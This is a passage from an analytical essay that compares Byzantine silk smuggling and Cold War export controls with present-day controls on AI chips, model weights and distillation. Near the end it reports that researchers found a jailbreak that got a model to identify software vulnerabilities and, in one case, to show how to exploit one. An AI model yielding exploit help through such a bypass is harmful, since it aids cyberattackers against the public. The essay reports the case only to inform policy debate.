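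The Soviets still obtained a great deal of Western technology despite export controls. Lind and Mastanduno report that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, created a directorate for acquiring it in 1963, and that by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were working on this worldwide. About sixty people at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley were assigned to obtain chips and chip designs. Western companies also helped willingly. Firms based in the United States and West Germany assisted with the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier refused the Soviets but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

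Governments weakened the controls too. Members could ask for an exception if a product had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use, and in the 1970s there were thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let one American company sell grinding machines for precision ball bearings, which probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate.

The US Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. On these figures, the Soviets were still years behind after a decade of theft on a huge scale. But the figures are shaky, and hard to reconcile with a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's export controls. He put the lead at only two to five years and said the controls contributed to it. The two estimates may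 measure different things.

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology put the quotas at risk. By the time Soviet engineers had copied and equipped a Western-style plant, Western companies had moved on. Some managers were so reluctant to work things out for themselves that they made British exporters of chemical equipment expand the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise.

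ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* gives CoCom more credit, saying that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", even though policy experts at the time often complained that it didn't. Both accounts accept that the West kept its technological lead, and they disagree mostly about why. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that the controls likely mattered, and they cite Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of the subject, as concluding that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military development. Nobody has separated the embargo's effect from that of central planning. This makes CoCom weak evidence that controls work, though the Soviet case is good evidence that a rival can steal a lot of technology and still not catch up.

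Lind and Mastanduno doubt that China will have the same trouble. Chinese firms compete internationally and have repeatedly absorbed foreign technology and improved on it. In solar power, China drew on Australian expertise and Californian venture capital, and it now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports. This record is a strong reason not to expect the same outcome as under CoCom.

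They also suggest that controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation by making chips scarce. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes a similar case, but also quotes an analyst, Sanders, who thinks the controls remain effective despite smuggling because they make AI development much more expensive for China. Both could be true if the controls raise China's costs now and strengthen its chip industry later. The evidence that they speed up innovation is thinner, because it consists largely of Chinese successes that came after the controls. China had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips for decades, and nobody knows how fast it would have advanced with continued access to the best foreign chips.

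## How well does the comparison fit AI chips and model weights?

The silkworm story fits model weights fairly well and AI chips badly. A few silkworm eggs can become a large stock, and anyone who holds a file of weights can copy it, but a smuggled chip can't produce more chips. Weights are useless without chips, though, much as silkworms are useless without mulberry leaves. The usefulness of stolen weights to a thief therefore depends partly on how well the chip controls work.

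| | Silkworm eggs | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it copy itself? | Yes, many times over in each generation | No | No, but anyone who has the file can copy it exactly |
| What else does a user need? | Mulberry trees, and people to reel or spin the silk | Electricity, cooling and networks | A large number of chips |
| How much tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice)? | A lot | Some to run a big cluster, far more to make the chips | Little to run the model, a lot to train a better one |
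| How easy is it to hide? | Very easy | Easy for a few chips, hard for thousands | Easy once the file is off the company's servers |
| How fast does it go out of date? | Hardly at all | Within a few years | Often within a year |

### Eggs multiply and chips don't

In Procopius's account, the monks told Justinian that each worm laid countless eggs. A domesticated silk moth lays roughly 300 to 500. Suppose the monks' first batch produced five females and enough males to mate with them. Suppose also that each female laid 400 eggs, one egg in ten survived to breed, and half the survivors were female.

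| Generation | Breeding females | Eggs laid | Moths that survive to breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 |

At one generation a year, this takes three years. The survival rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one egg in a hundred survives, the five females end up with 80 descendants instead of 80,000. But the stock grows as long as more than one egg in 200 survives to breed, so a single small leak can be enough to end a monopoly on silkworms. Building an industry would take longer, because the worms would run out of leaves long before the mulberry trees were ready.

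Smuggled chips don't multiply and become outdated over time, so they resemble smuggled silk cloth more than silkworm eggs. Another country would end a monopoly on chips by gaining the ability to make them, which depends on factories, lithography machines and experienced engineers. A country that relies on smuggling has to keep doing it and risks getting caught with each shipment.

### How many chips have leaked?

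The best public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled to China comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China.

Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI discounted this number for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI ran both calculations many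 times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about 530,000 for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second.

The overlap between the estimates is mildly reassuring, although both use some of the same cases. The diversion figure also depends heavily on two allegations, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, but explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres.

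The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters find a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

These numbers could mean that the controls are failing. If the top of the range is right, smugglers supplied most of China's AI computing power. But the same report also contains evidence that the controls still limit China's supply, even though some chips get through. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which nobody would pay if they could easily buy the chips legally. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is also only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If that is a third of what China has, China's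 total is about 9 per cent.

The controls don't explain all of that shortfall. In July 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and China then restricted imports of it.

Even so, the readings are compatible. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that goods also leaked in earlier decades, but that the leaks mattered less when the United States had no hostile rival close behind it. By his reasoning, a leak that CoCom could have tolerated might be serious now.

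### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese AI companies to rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, so these companies often did not need smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate excludes this rented computing power.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading AI company would use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires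 licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials fear diversion.

The Business Times reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes a forecast, so it is too early to count the delay as an effect of the rule. But Moonshot would probably not expect a delay if smuggled and Chinese-made chips could easily replace the lost access.

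The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already making seven-nanometre chips in 2023, but AI companies need advanced chips in enormous quantities. *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, described China's deficit in computing power as large and growing, and attributed it to restrictions on both chips and the equipment for making them. Moonshot's reported dependence on foreign data centres suggests that domestic production still hadn't closed the gap in November.

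China hasn't been cut off from the technology, but it hasn't caught up either. Justinian was in a similar position before the monks arrived. He could get silk, but at a high price and through a supplier he didn't trust.

### Stolen weights

Weights are closer to eggs because one successful theft could be enough. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. In some ways weights would be more useful to a thief than eggs, because they can be copied exactly, without feeding and breeding silkworms. A thief also gets the results of training without needing to understand how the developer achieved them. A stolen model would perform as well as the original on the same hardware, whereas Byzantium's silk thread may have been poorer than China's.

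*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes from this difference that chip controls can work and model controls can't. Chips are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, while a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds. That argument holds for weights that have already leaked, but it is much weaker evidence that other weights will leak. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers and can guard them, whereas Procopius mentions no one guarding the silkworm eggs in Serinda.

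No company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, but this is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim might not notice, or might notice and keep quiet. RAND warned in an older report on protecting weights that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require major investments that companies had to begin at once.

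A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by offering the model to the public, because it lacks the hardware and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The supply of chips would limit the thief as the supply of mulberry trees limited Byzantium. This limit matters less to an intelligence agency that wants to run the model for its own purposes, since it might have only a few hundred users instead of millions.

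Stolen weights also become outdated. A model that leads the field today may be unremarkable in a year, whereas a silkworm egg was as useful in 1052 as in 552. A company that stole a leading model and couldn't train a successor would soon have to steal another to keep up. Age matters less for some kinds of misuse, because a model that can help with a cyberattack keeps that ability after better models appear.

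### Distillation and unravelled silk

A rival can also learn from a closed model without having its weights, by distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and some sell tools for it. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, according to the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic made further accusations against labs including Alibaba and Xiaomi, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. China's commerce ministry has said that US officials' charges of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact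 or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports.

These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute, although CNAS notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. They also measure how much text the labs collected, not how much their models improved. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. It says that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens in one of DeepSeek's earlier training datasets. By its own numbers, a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is roughly one order of magnitude, not several.

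CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the labs can measure the benefit of distillation directly. Researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that competent firms wouldn't go to so much trouble if it didn't help. That makes some benefit likely, but it doesn't show whether distillation saves a lab two weeks or a year.

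Distillation is closer to the Roman reworking of Chinese silk than to the monks' smuggling of silkworm eggs. According to the *Brief History of Wei*, Romans unravelled Chinese silk and rewove it. Like distillers, they took a finished product, made by a process they couldn't observe, and turned it into something of their own. They also depended on the original producer for more, as distillers seem to. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

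By unravelling a bolt of Chinese silk, the Romans could get at most one bolt's worth of thread, and they had to buy more silk to make the next cloth. A model trained on another model's answers, by contrast, keeps what it has learned. Its developer can run it indefinitely after losing access to the original, and other labs can distil it in turn.

### Weights that need no smuggler

Many developers publish their weights. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of them is helping it close the gap with the United States. American cloud companies host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the labs that Anthropic accused in February. The silkworm story has no equivalent to developers giving away their weights.

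Publication is also irreversible. A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

Open models reduce what a developer gains by protecting its own. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a rival that can get a comparable capability by several routes, including theft, distillation and someone else's release. Each route has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by the total:

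expected wait = 1 / (rate of theft + rate of distillation + rate of release)

Suppose theft would take four years on average, and distillation and a comparable foreign release would take two years each. The rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5 a year, which sum to 1.25, so the rival waits 0.8 years on average. Perfect security would remove theft from the sum and raise the average wait to one year, gaining the developer less than two and a half months.

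These inputs are invented, and the answer depends on whether the other routes lead to an adequate substitute. If distilled and open models always stay well behind the frontier, theft is the only way to get the best model. In this example, perfect security would then protect that model for as long as it stayed ahead, instead of for four years on average. How good a substitute needs to be depends on what the rival wants to do with it. A model might be good enough to find software flaws but too weak to carry out a whole cyberattack.

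### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an order that led the company to switch them off. The order restricted access to the models but left their weights where they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it applied even to the company's own foreign employees.

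The government was worried about what users could make the model do. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic disagreed, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If so, the order withheld little from foreign attackers, at least for this technique.

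A ban on exporting the weights would not have addressed the government's worry, because customers never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not to its ordinary users.

This also made the order legally doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model remotely doesn't "release" its technology, and that regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology through the model's answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because, under the same regulations, sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

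The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

The order was closer to Byzantium's ban on exporting its best purple cloth than to a ban on exporting silkworms. The AI Diffusion Rule's short-lived controls on model weights had been more like a ban on exporting silkworms, and the November 2026 rule that tightened access to chips formally removed the export category for weights.
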